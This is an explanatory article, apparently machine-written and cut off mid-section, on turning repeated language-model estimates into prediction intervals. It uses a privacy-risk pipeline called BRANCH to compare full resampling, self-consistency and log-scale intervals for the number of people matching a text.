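# Prediction Intervals for Numbers Estimated by Language Models: Resampling, Self-Consistency, and the Trade-off Between Coverage and Width

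## What does a prediction interval for a language model's estimate mean?

A prediction interval is a range between two numbers that is meant to contain an unknown true value. It often comes with a probability, so a 90% prediction interval should contain the true value nine times in ten. Statisticians have long attached such intervals to their forecasts. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now produce numerical estimates too, and anyone using them needs some idea of how far off they might be.

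Sometimes the model gives a range unprompted. In *QuantSightBench*, Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.1 for the population of Montreal in 2027, and it gave a forecast of about 4.76 million with a "plausible range" of roughly 4.52 to 4.96 million. The model attached no probability to the range, so it's hard to say how often ranges like it should be right. When the model is run several times on the same question, its answers usually differ, and their spread can also be used to construct an interval.

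### Why the number changes from run to run

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software then picks one. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) describes this pick as a weighted random choice. A setting called temperature, T, controls how random the choice is. In the usual formula, the software raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one.

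Suppose the next token is "500" with probability 0.6 and "800" with probability 0.4. At temperature 1, the software samples with exactly those probabilities. At 0.5, it squares and rescales them, giving about 0.69 and 0.31. At 0, it always picks the more likely token, at least in theory. Every later token depends on the ones before it, so one early draw can lead to a completely different answer.

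In practice, even temperature 0 leaves some variation. Anthropic warns developers that results from its Claude models are not fully deterministic at 0.0, and *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) attributes the variation to hardware effects, such as the way graphics chips run calculations in parallel. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that such effects barely change token probabilities near 0 or 1 but considerably change those between 0.2 and 0.8. At temperatures above zero, these effects can change the generated text.

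Users also have less control over temperature than they once did. GPT-5 does not let them set it. According to *Claude Fable 5*, a documentation page from Amazon Web Services, that model's temperature must be left unset or at 1.0, and Anthropic tells developers to omit the setting for Claude Fable 5.1 too. Users can still rerun these models and collect the answers, but they can't use temperature to widen or narrow the spread.

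Models usually write out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they give a number, so the randomness affects the reasoning as well as the number. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a parking lot that holds 3 cars when 2 more arrive. Instead of replying "5", the model writes that there are 3 cars, that 2 more arrive and that 3 + 2 = 5, and then gives the answer. A pipeline splits the work further, into a fixed series of model calls in which each step uses the output of earlier ones.

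### The running task: how many people match this text?

In *Probabilistic Reasoning with LLMs for Privacy Risk Estimation*, Zheng, Das and colleagues (2025) asked models to estimate k, the number of people in the world who match all of the few personal details someone mentions in a Reddit post or a message to a chatbot. The true value can rarely be looked up. The smaller k is, the easier the writer is to identify.

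The number of people who fit a description, k, is the population times the probability that a person in it fits. In an invented example, a woman mentions that she lives in a town of 40,000 people, works in tech and is on maternity leave. If 5% of the residents work in tech, and 3% of those are on maternity leave, k is 40,000 × 0.05 × 0.03 = 60.

A chain of thought can do all this in one go, but Zheng and colleagues also built a pipeline, BRANCH, that splits it into steps. The model first picks the details worth estimating and puts them in order. It then decides which details depend on which, turns them into questions such as "what share of this town's tech workers are on maternity leave?", and estimates an answer to each. Ordinary code combines the answers into k. Two runs can therefore disagree because one left out a detail that the other counted, or because both asked the same questions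 but estimated slightly different percentages.

Human annotators used published statistics to estimate "gold" values of k for 220 documents, for comparison with the models' estimates. When the annotators used the same method on 100 groups whose true size was on record, they were off by 22.24% on average, which Zheng and colleagues note is close to the census's own margin of error.

The gold values range from 1 to 56,240,520, so plain subtraction is a poor way to measure error. An error of 500 people is negligible when the gold value is 50 million but very large when it is 2. Zheng and colleagues therefore measure error in bits, as the absolute difference between log₂ of the estimate and log₂ of the gold value, so an estimate that is double or half the gold value is off by one bit.

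Here, the number of bits, log₂(k), is the number of yes-or-no questions needed to single out one person among k if each question halves the group. That is ten questions for a k of 1,024 and just under 26 for the largest gold value. A k of 1 requires no questions because the writer is already the only person who fits. Even then, only somebody who knows every detail in the post, such as a friend or colleague, could identify the writer, not everyone on the internet.

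Percentage error also adjusts for scale, but it penalizes overestimates much more than underestimates. If the true k is 2 and the model guesses 100, the percentage error is 4,900%. If the true k is 100 and the model guesses 2, it is only 98%. The log error is 5.64 bits in both cases. In the experiments, average percentage error made GPT-4o with a chain of thought look about four times worse than the open model LLaMA-3.1-70B (113,157% against 26,208%), although GPT-4o did better on every other measure. A few enormous overestimates can produce an average that high.

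### Coverage, width and calibration

An interval for k from 250 to 1,000 has a width of 750 people, or 2 bits, since 1,000 is four times 250 and log₂(4) = 2. An interval from 250,000 to 1,000,000 is a thousand times wider in people but has the same width in bits. For a quantity like k, we can compare intervals for different texts only if we measure their widths in bits.

Coverage is the share of questions on which the interval contains the true value. If a model produces intervals for ten texts and seven of the intervals contain the true value, coverage is 70%. Intervals are calibrated when coverage equals the stated level, so 70% is too low for 90% intervals. Ten texts are only weak evidence of miscalibration, though, because a perfectly calibrated method would capture the true value in seven or fewer of ten texts about 7% of the time by chance. Calibration describes a method over many questions,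 since a single interval either contains the true value or misses it.

(It also has a looser use. Zheng and colleagues call models "well-calibrated" because estimates that vary more between runs are more often wrong. That can hold while every interval is far too narrow.)

A model can get high coverage just by giving very wide intervals. Qin and Andriushchenko point out that a model which always predicts the interval from minus infinity to plus infinity has perfect coverage. For a count of people, zero to infinity also has perfect coverage, and so does "between 1 and 8 billion", which contains k for any text that a living person writes. This interval is about 33 bits wide, and it gives the writer no information because it would have been the same whatever she had written.

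A forecaster can be calibrated and still give useless intervals. They could get exactly 90% coverage by answering "zero to infinity" on nine questions out of ten and giving a range that is certainly wrong on the tenth. Intervals therefore need to be judged on width and coverage together, and scoring rules differ mainly in how they trade one against the other.

### Ranges that are easy to confuse

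Suppose five runs on the same text give 412, 495, 530, 610 and 1,150. The range from 412 to 1,150 shows how much the model's answers vary, but it may not contain the true k. If the model mistakes which town the writer lives in, and makes the same mistake on every run, all five answers could be close together and wrong by a factor of ten. A thousand more runs would measure the spread of the model's answers more precisely but would not correct that error.

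A prediction interval is a claim about k itself. Deriving one from the spread of a model's answers requires either assuming that the answers vary from run to run about as much as they differ from k, or checking the intervals against questions with known answers. The assumption is convenient, but it is the part of the method most likely to be wrong.

Readers of AI papers far more often see a confidence interval for a benchmark average. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions, and the average score on it is uncertain too. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, estimates that uncertainty by bootstrapping over problems, that is, redrawing the set of problems at random many times, with repeats allowed, and measuring how much the average changes. Wang and colleagues give a simpler figure, 74.4% ± 0.1 on one mathematics test, where the ± reflects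 ten repetitions of the whole experiment. Neither figure describes how far off the model is on any one question. Adding questions narrows the interval around an average but not the prediction interval for a single woman's k.

The vocabulary makes this worse. At one point Qin and Andriushchenko themselves write "confidence intervals" for what are plainly prediction intervals.

### Majority voting, and why it suits estimates badly

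Self-consistency, the best-known use of repeated runs, produces a single answer rather than an interval. Wang and colleagues proposed it in 2022. They gave a model a few worked examples, sampled 40 chains of thought for each question, and kept the most common final answer. They hypothesized that correct chains, even when their reasoning differs, reach the same answer more often than incorrect ones do.

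On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, voting raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B to 74.4%, from 56.5% with a single chain built by taking the likeliest token at each step. The gains on newer models can be much smaller. Loo (2025), in *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, found that 15 chains raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on the mathematics test MATH-500 from 98% to 99.6%, at about fifteen times the cost. However, Loo had a second model choose the most consistent answer instead of counting votes, and a model that starts at 98% has little left to gain. Voting can also do harm. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) points out that if a model's likeliest answer is wrong, extra samples make that answer more certain to win.

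A more basic problem with estimates is that a vote needs answers that repeat exactly, and Wang and colleagues restrict the method to questions whose answer comes from a "fixed answer set". Eleven chains can all reach 18 on a maths problem, but the five estimates above, from 412 to 1,150, are all different, so the vote is a five-way tie. When such estimates do coincide, it may be only because the model tends to produce round numbers. *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation* (2023) presents a variant in which the model itself picks the most consistent of the sampled answers. That helps with free text, but the standard for mathematical answers is still an exact match.

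Even when numbers do repeat, the most common one may be a poor choice. Lukasik, Narasimhan and colleagues (2024), in *Regression-aware Inference with LLMs*, give the example of a model guessing how many stars a reviewer gave a product. It puts probability 0.3 on one star, 0.3 on three and 0.4 on five. A vote would pick five. But if the model's probabilities are right, a guess of five will be off by 1.8 stars on average, and a guess of three by 1.4. The most common answer is best when only an exact match counts. When the size of the error matters, the median minimises the average absolute error, and the mean minimises the average squared error.

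Lukasik and colleagues tested this on sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity from 0 to 5. With the largest PaLM-2 model they tried, the mean of 16 samples had a root mean square error of 0.610, compared with 0.989 for the most likely of the 16. The mean was only slightly better than taking the most likely token at each step, which gave an error of 0.628, and they found that the benefit generally shrinks as models grow.

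The choice between mean and median matters more for k than for star ratings, because one large answer can raise the mean considerably. The five estimates have a median of 530 and a mean of about 639. The median is the natural choice on a log scale because taking logarithms keeps the answers in the same order, so the middle answer doesn't change. Zheng and colleagues nonetheless average the raw values of k.

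They also use Wang's term "self-consistency" differently. In their comparison, it means repeating only the step of BRANCH that estimates the percentages and populations, while keeping the chosen details and questions fixed. They then average the resulting numbers or form an interval from them, instead of taking a vote as the 2022 method does.

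## How is an interval built by running the whole model or pipeline again?

The simplest way to get several answers is full resampling, in which the software runs the whole chain of thought or pipeline several times on the same text, carries nothing over between runs, and builds an interval from the final numbers. The spread of those numbers depends on how many choices the model makes along the way, and in BRANCH it makes many.

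### The steps of BRANCH

Suppose the invented tech worker, on maternity leave in a town of 40,000 people, also mentions in her post that she is left-handed and that her manager keeps emailing her.

*Beyond Direct Identifiers* (Li, Yu and Hirschberg, 2026) describes BRANCH's first step as selecting the details that a model can plausibly estimate from population statistics. The town, the job, the leave and the left-handedness all qualify. Nobody publishes figures on managers who email people on leave, so the model should drop that detail. The selection can greatly change k. If one person in ten is left-handed, a run that omits her handedness produces a k ten times as large as a run that includes it.

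Next, the model puts the details in order. It needs an order because of the chain rule of probability, which splits the chance that somebody fits every detail into a product of simpler chances:

P(tech, leave, left-handed) = P(tech) × P(leave | tech) × P(left-handed | tech, leave)

The vertical bar means "given", so P(leave | tech) is the share of tech workers who are on maternity leave. With perfect figures, any order gives the same product. If 5% of the residents work in tech and 3% of those are on leave, then 0.15% of the residents are tech workers on leave. In the other order, if 1.5% of the residents are on leave and 10% of those work in tech, the answer is again 0.15%. But a model's estimate of how many people work in tech may be decent while its estimate of how many mothers on leave do is rough, so two runs that use different orders can produce different values of k.

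The model then identifies which other details each detail depends on. This produces a Bayesian network, a diagram that links each detail only to those that affect its probability. Handedness has nothing to do with someone's job or leave, so P(left-handed | tech, leave) reduces to P(left-handed). This helps a lot because there are good figures on left-handedness in the general population, but none for one town's tech workers on maternity leave.

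Leaving out a link that should be there is a mistake, though. If the model treats leave as unrelated to the job, it uses the 1.5% for all residents instead of the 3% for tech workers, and k comes out half as large as it should. Li and colleagues note that BRANCH can often underestimate k because it assumes independence, which they consider justifiable in a privacy tool because the error is on the cautious side. But assuming independence can also overestimate k. If a fifth of the town is retired, a model that assumes independence will calculate that 120 residents are both retired and on maternity leave.

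The model then turns each probability into a plain-English question and answers each one separately. The wording can change the answer, since "people who work in tech" might include a school technician, while "software developers" would not. The answers come from what the model learned in training. Li and colleagues, who built a cheaper version of BRANCH, consider this a more serious problem than the independence assumption, because nothing ties their estimates to real population statistics.

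Finally, ordinary code multiplies the answers: 40,000 × 0.05 × 0.03 × 0.10 = 6 people. Because the last step is a multiplication, errors measured in bits add up:

log₂(k) = log₂(population) + log₂(first share) + log₂(second share) + …

If a run estimates both the share in tech and the share on leave at twice their true values, each estimate is off by one bit and k is four times too large. If it doubles one share and halves the other, the errors cancel and k is exactly right. The runs differ by factors rather than by a fixed number of people, which will matter for the choice of scale below.

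### How one chain of thought differs

In a single chain of thought, the model does all of this itself, including the multiplication, so it may make arithmetic errors that code would avoid. Each estimate also depends on everything the model has already written. If it has just described the town as small and rural, it may well estimate that fewer people work in tech, whereas BRANCH uses a separate question for each share.

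The pipeline also records every intermediate choice, so it can keep the early choices and repeat only the estimates. Zheng and colleagues build their self-consistency intervals this way. A single chain has no intermediate point to restart from, so the only natural way to resample it is to run it again from the beginning.

Running the pipeline repeatedly takes many model calls. Suppose it uses one call to select the details, one to order them, and three for each of five details: one to find the dependencies, one to write the question and one to answer it. Each run then takes 17 calls and five runs take 85, compared with five calls for five chains of thought. Li and colleagues describe BRANCH as accurate but costly, and their software saves calls by reusing an earlier answer when a new question is nearly identical. This is sensible for a single estimate, but in full resampling, later runs would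 copy their percentages from the first and agree much more closely than the model's own answers do. Measuring the spread therefore requires turning this reuse off.

The pipeline does more work than a chain of thought, but its answers are hardly steadier. Zheng and colleagues ran each method five times per text at temperature 0.7 and divided the standard deviation of the five values of k by their mean. This ratio averaged 1.013 for BRANCH and 1.072 for a chain of thought, so with either method a run typically differed from the mean of the five runs by about as much as the mean itself.

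### Mean plus or minus two standard deviations

To turn five runs into an interval, Zheng and colleagues take the mean of the five values, subtract two standard deviations for the lower end and add two for the upper end. If the lower end comes out below 1, they set it to 1, since the writer is always one of the people who fit. With x̄ for the mean and s for the standard deviation, the interval runs

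from max(1, x̄ − 2s) to x̄ + 2s.

The 2 is a familiar choice because about 95% of the values in a normal distribution (the bell curve) lie within two standard deviations of the true mean.

Suppose five runs on another post give 200, 500, 800, 1,500 and 6,000. Their mean is 1,800, and their standard deviation is about 2,397 (dividing by 4, one less than the number of runs). The interval extends two standard deviations, or about 4,794, on each side of the mean. The lower end would be −2,994, so the rule sets it to 1. The upper end is 6,594.

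The interval is therefore 1 to 6,594, which is 12.7 bits wide. The runs range from 200 to 6,000, or 4.9 bits. Almost all of the difference comes from the lower end, where the interval extends down to 1 although the lowest run gave 200.

### Why the lower end is so often 1

The lower end reaches the floor of 1 whenever 2s is at least x̄ − 1, or roughly whenever the standard deviation is more than half the mean. The ratio of standard deviation to mean is 1.33 in the example, and the reported average is about 1.0. At a ratio of 1.0, the formula gives a lower end of minus the mean, which is far below the floor, and an upper end of three times the mean.

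An average ratio of 1.013 means that at least about 30% of the texts have a ratio above one half. Five positive numbers can't have a ratio above √5, or about 2.24, which they approach when one is far larger than the other four. The 30% minimum assumes that every text above one half has this extreme ratio and that every other text is exactly at one half. Few texts can be that extreme, so the real share is probably much higher.

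This is awkward for a privacy tool, because the writer should care about the lower end, which describes the worst case, where the fewest people fit. When the rule sets the lower end to 1, the writer learns that she might be the only person who fits. She would learn the same thing if the runs had been 200,000, 500,000, 800,000, 1,500,000 and 6,000,000, so for texts like these the interval is effectively only an upper limit.

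### Why a stray run always stretches the interval

The 6,000 in the example might come from a run that did not account for a detail. The other four runs have a mean of 750 and a standard deviation of 557. Their interval is 1 to 1,864, so including the 6,000 more than triples the upper end.

A reader might expect a rule based on two standard deviations to leave such a run outside, as a rule like this often does with an oddity in a large sample. With five runs it never can. Suppose one run lies a distance d above the mean. The other four must together lie d below it, because differences from the mean always add up to zero. Their squares are smallest when they share this equally, at d/4 each. The five squares then add up to d² + 4 × (d/4)² = 1.25d², and dividing by 4 and taking the root gives a standard deviation of at least 0.559d. So d is at most 1/0.559 = 1.79 standard deviations, however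 wild the run. Shiffler proved the general version in 1988: in a sample of n values, none lies more than (n − 1)/√n standard deviations from the mean. Six is the smallest n for which this limit exceeds 2. (Some software divides by 5 instead of 4 when it computes the standard deviation of five values. The limit is then exactly 2, so a stray run still can't fall outside.)

In the example, the 6,000 is 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, already close to the limit. If that run had returned 60,000 instead, it would be 1.79 standard deviations above the mean, and the interval would be 1 to about 65,600. As a stray run gets larger, the upper end of the interval rises too, settling at about 9% above the stray value.

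An extreme value inflates the standard deviation, which makes the value look less extreme. Statisticians call this masking. *Multiple Outliers in Small Samples* (2016) extends the limit to several outliers and finds that it falls as their number grows. If two of the five runs miss the same detail and return the same huge number, neither can be more than 1.10 standard deviations from the mean.

The rule should still keep stray runs. A run that returns 6,000 may be the only one that got the details right, and if the model produces such an answer one time in five, a range for its answers ought to include it. But the formula treats a run with a plausible alternative reading the same as one with a misplaced decimal point. With BRANCH, someone can at least check the record to see which details the stray run counted.

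### How often would the interval catch a sixth run?

The answer from a sixth run of the pipeline would fall inside the interval less than 95% of the time. The 2 in the formula gives 95% coverage when the true mean and standard deviation are known, but five runs provide only rough estimates of both.

Luko and Neubauer explain in the magazine ASTM Standardization News (2011) that an interval for the next value has to allow for both the scatter of single values and the error in the sample mean. Their example is a set of 22 adhesion tests on an alloy, with a mean of 13.71 and a standard deviation of 3.55. The 95% confidence interval for the true mean runs from 12.14 to 15.28. By their formula, the 95% prediction interval for the next test is about 6.2 to 21.3, almost five times as wide.

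NIST's *Prediction Limits*, a manual page from the US standards agency, gives the same formula in a form that covers a single new value:

x̄ ± t × s × √(1/n + 1)

Here t comes from Student's t distribution, which resembles the normal distribution but has heavier tails to account for uncertainty in the standard deviation. With n = 5, the square root is 1.095, so a multiplier of 2 corresponds to t = 2/1.095 = 1.83. With five values, the t distribution puts about 86% of its probability between −1.83 and 1.83, so even if the runs are perfectly normal, the interval misses the sixth run about one time in seven. With ten runs, the same multiplier would give an interval that contains the next run 91% of the time. To get 95% from five runs, the multiplier has to be 3.04.

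The runs are not normally distributed. A normal distribution whose standard deviation equals its mean would put 16% of its values below zero, and a count of people can't be negative. NIST describes the formula as fairly robust to non-normal data unless either sample is small or the data are badly skewed, and it warns that a single future value counts as a small sample. Here both samples are small, with five old values of k and one new one, and the resampled values have a long upper tail. The 86% is therefore best read as what the rule would achieve under ideal conditions.

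A cruder interval uses the range from the lowest run to the highest, which requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution. If a sixth run comes from the same process as the first five, each of the six is equally likely to be the largest, so the sixth has a one in six chance of being the largest and the same chance of being the smallest. It therefore falls between the lowest and highest of the first five with probability 4/6, or 67%. In general, ignoring ties, the range of n runs contains the next one with probability (n − 1)/(n + 1). Reaching 90% takes 19 runs, and 95% takes 39.

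Because of masking, no run among five can lie more than two standard deviations from their mean. The interval of Zheng and colleagues therefore always contains the whole range of the five runs, apart from any value below the floor of 1, so a sixth run will fall inside it at least 67% of the time, however skewed the answers are.

All of these percentages are about the model's next answer, not about the true k.

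### The same five runs on a log scale

Since the pipeline multiplies its estimates, it makes sense to build the interval from the logarithms of the answers. If a run's error is the sum of several small, unrelated errors in bits, these logs should be roughly normal even when the answers are badly skewed. NIST's software has a standard option that takes logs, computes the limits and converts them back.

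The five runs have log₂ values of 7.64, 8.97, 9.64, 10.55 and 12.55. Their mean is 9.87 and their standard deviation is 1.84, so an interval of two standard deviations either side of the mean runs from 6.20 to 13.54, or about 74 to 11,900 people. Its midpoint on the log scale corresponds to 936 people, well below the ordinary mean of 1,800, because taking logs reduces the influence of the one large run.

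| Rule applied to the five runs | Interval for k | Width in bits | Chance of catching a sixth run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest to highest run | 200 to 6,000 | 4.9 | 67%, for any distribution |
| Mean ± 2 standard deviations | 1 to 6,594 | 12.7 | 86% if the runs are normal |
| The same on log₂ values | 74 to 11,900 | 7.3 | 86% if the logs are normal |
| Log₂ values, ± 3.04 standard deviations | 20 to 44,900 | 11.2 | 95% if the logs are normal |

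The clearest improvement is that the lower end now depends on the runs. Multiplying every run's estimate by a thousand would multiply both ends by a thousand. The interval is almost twice as wide in people as the one on the plain scale, but more than five bits narrower. Whether width in people or in bits matters more depends on the use. For privacy, the difference between 1 and 74 people matters far more than the difference between 6,594 and 11,900. Li and colleagues use a log scale for a similar reason when they turn k into a score between 0 and 1. Dividing k by their fallback population of 400 million would give almost zero for both 1,000 and 100,000 people, whereas dividing the logs gives about 0.35 and 0.58.

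Taking logs doesn't solve the problems of having so few runs. The limit of 1.79 standard deviations applies to any five numbers, including logs, so a stray run still can't fall outside the interval. Instead, it stretches both ends. If the 6,000 becomes 60,000, the log interval widens from 74–11,900 to about 18–119,600. The chance of catching a sixth run is still 86% at best. When five runs disagree this much, raising that chance to 95% takes an interval whose upper end is more than two thousand times its lower end, as the last row of the table shows.

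The assumption that the logs of the answers are normally distributed can also fail. It works when runs disagree slightly over percentages. But when one run accounts for left-handedness and another doesn't, their answers differ by a factor of ten, and the runs may form two clusters with nothing between them, a distribution that no change of scale would make normal.

The log scale works much worse than the plain scale when a stray run is far too low. Suppose the run that gave 200 had instead counted one rare detail too many and returned 2. On the plain scale this hardly matters, because 2 and 200 are both small next to 6,000, and the interval is 1 to 6,623. On the log scale, 2 is more than six bits below 200, so the standard deviation jumps from 1.84 to 4.43 bits. The lower end drops below 1, so the floor applies again, and the upper end rises more than fourteenfold, to about 172,000.

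## How does a self-consistency interval differ, and why is it narrower?

Full resampling lets every choice in the pipeline vary. For a self-consistency interval, the software runs BRANCH once, stopping when it has a list of questions, and then asks the model each question several times, so only the answers vary.

That single pass determines which details count, how they are ordered and linked, and how each question is worded. If it leaves out the tech worker's left-handedness, every repeat leaves it out too, so k stays about ten times too large no matter how many answers the software collects.

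Asking again can't reveal such a mistake, because the prompt that Zheng and colleagues use for this step contains some worked examples and the question, but not the woman's post. When the model estimates "the percentage of people who have social anxiety", nothing in the prompt indicates that the writer is also autistic. The majority-vote method of Wang and colleagues is also called self-consistency, but it is closer to full resampling in this respect, since it samples whole chains of reasoning.

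### From repeated answers to an interval

The software first builds a small interval for each question. If p̄ is the mean of the sampled answers and s their standard deviation, the interval for a share has

lower end: p̄ − 2s, or the smallest sampled answer if p̄ − 2s is zero or less

upper end: p̄ + 2s, or 1 if p̄ + 2s is more than 1.

A share can't exceed 1, and a share of zero would make k zero. Population questions get similar bounds. The software then combines the lower ends into a lower end for k, and the upper ends into an upper end.

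Take an invented post with two details and a population of 50,000, which for simplicity is the same in every repeat. The model answers each question five times:

| Question | Sampled answers | Mean | Standard deviation | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First share | 0.10, 0.10, 0.12, 0.10, 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.0141 | 0.0717 to 0.1283 |
| Second share | 0.20, 0.20, 0.25, 0.20, 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.0354 | 0.1293 to 0.2707 |

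The lower end for k is 50,000 × 0.0717 × 0.1293, or about 464 people. The upper end is 50,000 × 0.1283 × 0.2707, or about 1,736, so the interval is 1.9 bits wide. The means give a single estimate of 1,000.

The paper uses σ for a standard deviation in the formula for full resampling but for a variance in this one, which is why this formula contains 2√σ. An implementer who substituted the standard deviation for σ in this formula would get an interval from 600 to about 9,700 in this example.

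The rule for the lower end can make the interval narrower when the answers disagree more. Suppose the five answers to a question are 1%, 2%, 2%, 2% and 4%. Two standard deviations almost equal the mean, so the lower end is 0.009%, more than a hundred times below the lowest answer. If the last answer is 5% instead of 4%, the formula gives a negative number, so the rule uses the smallest answer, 1%, as the lower end. The interval shrinks from 8.9 bits to 2.4. This happens only when the standard deviation is close to half the mean, and computing the bounds on logarithms would avoid it.

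### The variation that a fixed structure hides

Call everything that the first pass decides the structure: the details, their order, the dependencies and the questions. Two full runs can produce different values of k because they use different structures, or because they use the same structure and get different answers. The law of total variance separates these two sources. Dustin and Clarke (2024), in *A Conservation Law for Posterior Predictive Variance*, use it to find out what drives the length of prediction intervals, and state it as

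Var(W) = E[Var(W | Z)] + Var[E(W | Z)].

Here W is the value of k from a full run and Z is the structure. E stands for an average and Var for a variance, the square of the standard deviation. The first term is the variance in k as the answers change within a fixed structure, averaged over all the structures the model might choose. The second term measures how much the average k differs between structures.

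A self-consistency interval reflects only the first term. (Strictly, it doesn't even measure that average, because it looks at a single structure, which may have steadier or shakier answers than most.)

How much this leaves out depends on how much k changes when the structure changes. Zheng and colleagues describe a post whose writer is autistic and has social anxiety. OpenAI's o3-mini, working in a single chain of thought, used 10% as the prevalence of social anxiety, but Zheng and colleagues put it at 50% among autistic people. Ignoring that one dependency makes k five times too small, an error of 2.3 bits.

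The 50% is at the high end of published estimates. *A unique neural and behavioral profile of social anxiety in autism* gives 30% to 50% for autistic people, about four times the general rate. *Correlations Between the Development of Social Anxiety and Individuals With Autism* gives "as high as 50%", compared with 7–13% for everyone else. Even at 30%, the missing link would make k three times too small.

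Suppose that 2,000 autistic people fit all the writer's other details. With the link, k is 1,000, and without it, k is 200. Suppose also that repeated answers to the question have a standard deviation equal to a tenth of their mean. The self-consistency interval is then 800 to 1,200 if the first pass included the link, and 160 to 240 if it didn't. Both intervals are only 0.6 bits wide, and they are far from overlapping.

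If half of all full runs include the link, the average k is 600. The standard deviations within the two structures are 100 and 20 people, so the first term is the average of 100² and 20², which is 5,200. Each structure's average is 400 away from 600, so the second term is 400², or 160,000. A self-consistency interval leaves out this second term, which is 97% of the variance.

The second term is sometimes small. Dustin and Clarke point out that it is zero if only one structure is considered, or if all the plausible structures give the same prediction. A post that mentions only a city and an age may leave so few choices in how to make the estimate that the narrow interval omits very little uncertainty.

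### An old mistake in forecasting

Statisticians made the same omission long before language models. Draper (1995), in *Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty*, criticises the common practice of searching for a single best model structure and then calculating as if it were known to be correct. Draper splits the total variance into within-structure and between-structure parts, and says that this practice sets the between-structure part to zero, "often inappropriately".

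One of Draper's examples is a 1980 forecast of oil prices by a working group at Stanford University. The group ran ten economic models under twelve scenarios, but its report focused on one "reference" scenario. Under that scenario, the models' forecasts for 1986 averaged about $39 a barrel. The spread between them implied a 90% range of $27 to $51, but the actual price was about $13.

Draper recalculated the forecast with all twelve scenarios and added an assumed prediction error for each model. The variance was 895, with 354 from differences between scenarios, 363 from differences between models and 178 from prediction error. The original range had reflected only the differences between models. The new 90% range was about $20 to $92, which still excluded the actual value of $13, although that value no longer seemed impossible. Including more sources of variation makes an interval reflect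 more of the uncertainty, but it can't guarantee that the interval contains the true value.

### How much do the fixed steps matter in BRANCH?

The social anxiety mistake came from a chain of thought, not from BRANCH, which has a separate step for finding dependencies. When Zheng and colleagues examined BRANCH's wrong estimates, they attributed none to missing dependencies. With GPT-4o, they traced 25% of the errors to selecting too few details, 37% to the questions (many were too specific to answer well) and 37% to the answers. Self-consistency keeps the selected details and the questions fixed, and those two steps accounted for about 63% of the errors with GPT-4o and 67% with o3-mini.

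But even full resampling won't reveal an error that the model repeats on every run, such as leaving out the same detail.

The sizes of the errors also suggest that mistakes in the answers alone are unlikely to explain BRANCH's error, even though the comparison is crude. Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4o on human-written questions about single attributes with known answers, and its estimates were off by 17.45% on average. If a post leads to four such questions and all four answers are too low by that much, k is off by about 1.1 bits. BRANCH's estimates with GPT-4o were off by 2.16 bits on average. The comparison is crude because averages hide a few very bad answers and BRANCH's questions are often harder than the human-written ones.

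Zheng and colleagues also tested what happens when the dependencies are forced to one extreme or the other. They counted an estimate as correct if it was within a factor of five of the gold value, and reused as much of the original runs as they could:

| Dependencies, with GPT-4o | All texts | Reddit posts | Chatbot conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the model | 67.0% | 66.9% | 67.1% |
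| None | 54.8% | 48.3% | 67.1% |
| Every detail depends on all earlier ones | 62.6% | 65.6% | 57.0% |

Ignoring dependencies did a lot of harm on Reddit posts and none on chatbot conversations, while including all of them did the reverse. These changes are much larger than the differences between two ordinary runs would be, so the table doesn't measure the second term of the variance. It shows that no simple default is safe for every text, so it would be unwise to treat the structure chosen in the first pass as certain.

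Full resampling handles this better, but five runs is a small sample. If the model leaves out an important link one time in five, the chance that all five runs include it or all five omit it is about one in three, and then the interval contains no variation from that source. The runs also weight each structure by how often the model chooses it, which may have little to do with how likely that structure is to be right.

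### Some of the narrowness comes from the formula

Zheng and colleagues' self-consistency intervals average 3.8 bits wide, compared with 11.0 for full resampling of BRANCH. The two methods also use different rules for the lower end of the interval, so the missing variation may not explain the whole gap.

The full-resampling rule turned the five runs that gave 200, 500, 800, 1,500 and 6,000 into an interval from 1 to 6,594, or 12.7 bits. Now suppose the same numbers were five answers to a single population question, and the self-consistency rule were applied to them as it is to shares. Two standard deviations below the mean is still less than zero, but the lower end becomes the smallest answer, 200, instead of 1. The interval is then 200 to 6,594, or 5.0 bits, which is 7.7 bits narrower even though the numbers vary just as much.

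In the social anxiety example, the mean is 600 and the total variance is 165,200, so the rule for full resampling gives an interval from 1 to about 1,413, which is 10.5 bits wide. An interval from 160 to 1,200 would cover both self-consistency intervals and be only 2.9 bits wide. The full-resampling interval should be wider here, but most of its extra width comes from the floor of 1.

The ratio of standard deviation to mean averaged 0.854 for self-consistency and 1.013 for full resampling, but the two ratios are not comparable, so they don't show how much the values of k really differ in spread. For self-consistency, Zheng and colleagues define the total variance as the sum of the variances of the individual answers, which is not the variance of their product. The variance of a product depends on how large each answer's variance is relative to the square of its mean. In the two-share example,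 the second share has more than six times the variance of the first, but when each variance is divided by the square of that share's mean, the ratio is only about 1.6.

A fair comparison would apply the same rule to both sets of results, preferably on a log scale. Without that comparison, we cannot tell how much of the 7.2-bit difference between the two averages comes from holding the structure fixed.

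### Multiplying all the lower ends makes the interval wider

The method also widens the interval by assuming that all the answers are wrong in the same direction at once. The lower end for k is the value it would take if every answer were two standard deviations too low, and the upper end is the value it would take if they were all two standard deviations too high.

There is no reason to expect repeated answers to separate questions to move together like this. If the answers are independent and normally distributed, any given answer is at least two standard deviations too low about 2.3% of the time. Two given answers are both that low about once in 1,900 tries, and four are all that low about once in 3.7 million.

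Scientists who combine several uncertain measurements usually account for some of the errors cancelling. NIST describes the standard method, the law of propagation of uncertainty, which estimates the variance of the result from the variances of the inputs and takes the square root to get the standard deviation. For a product of independent inputs, the squared relative standard deviations of the inputs approximately add up to that of the product. In the two-share example these are 14.1% and 17.7%, so k has a relative standard deviation of √(0.141² + 0.177²), or about 22.6%. Two standard deviations either side of 1,000 gives an interval of 547 to 1,453, which is 1.4 bits wide, compared with 1.9 bits from multiplying all the ends.

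The difference grows with the number of questions. Suppose every answer has a standard deviation of 15% of its mean:

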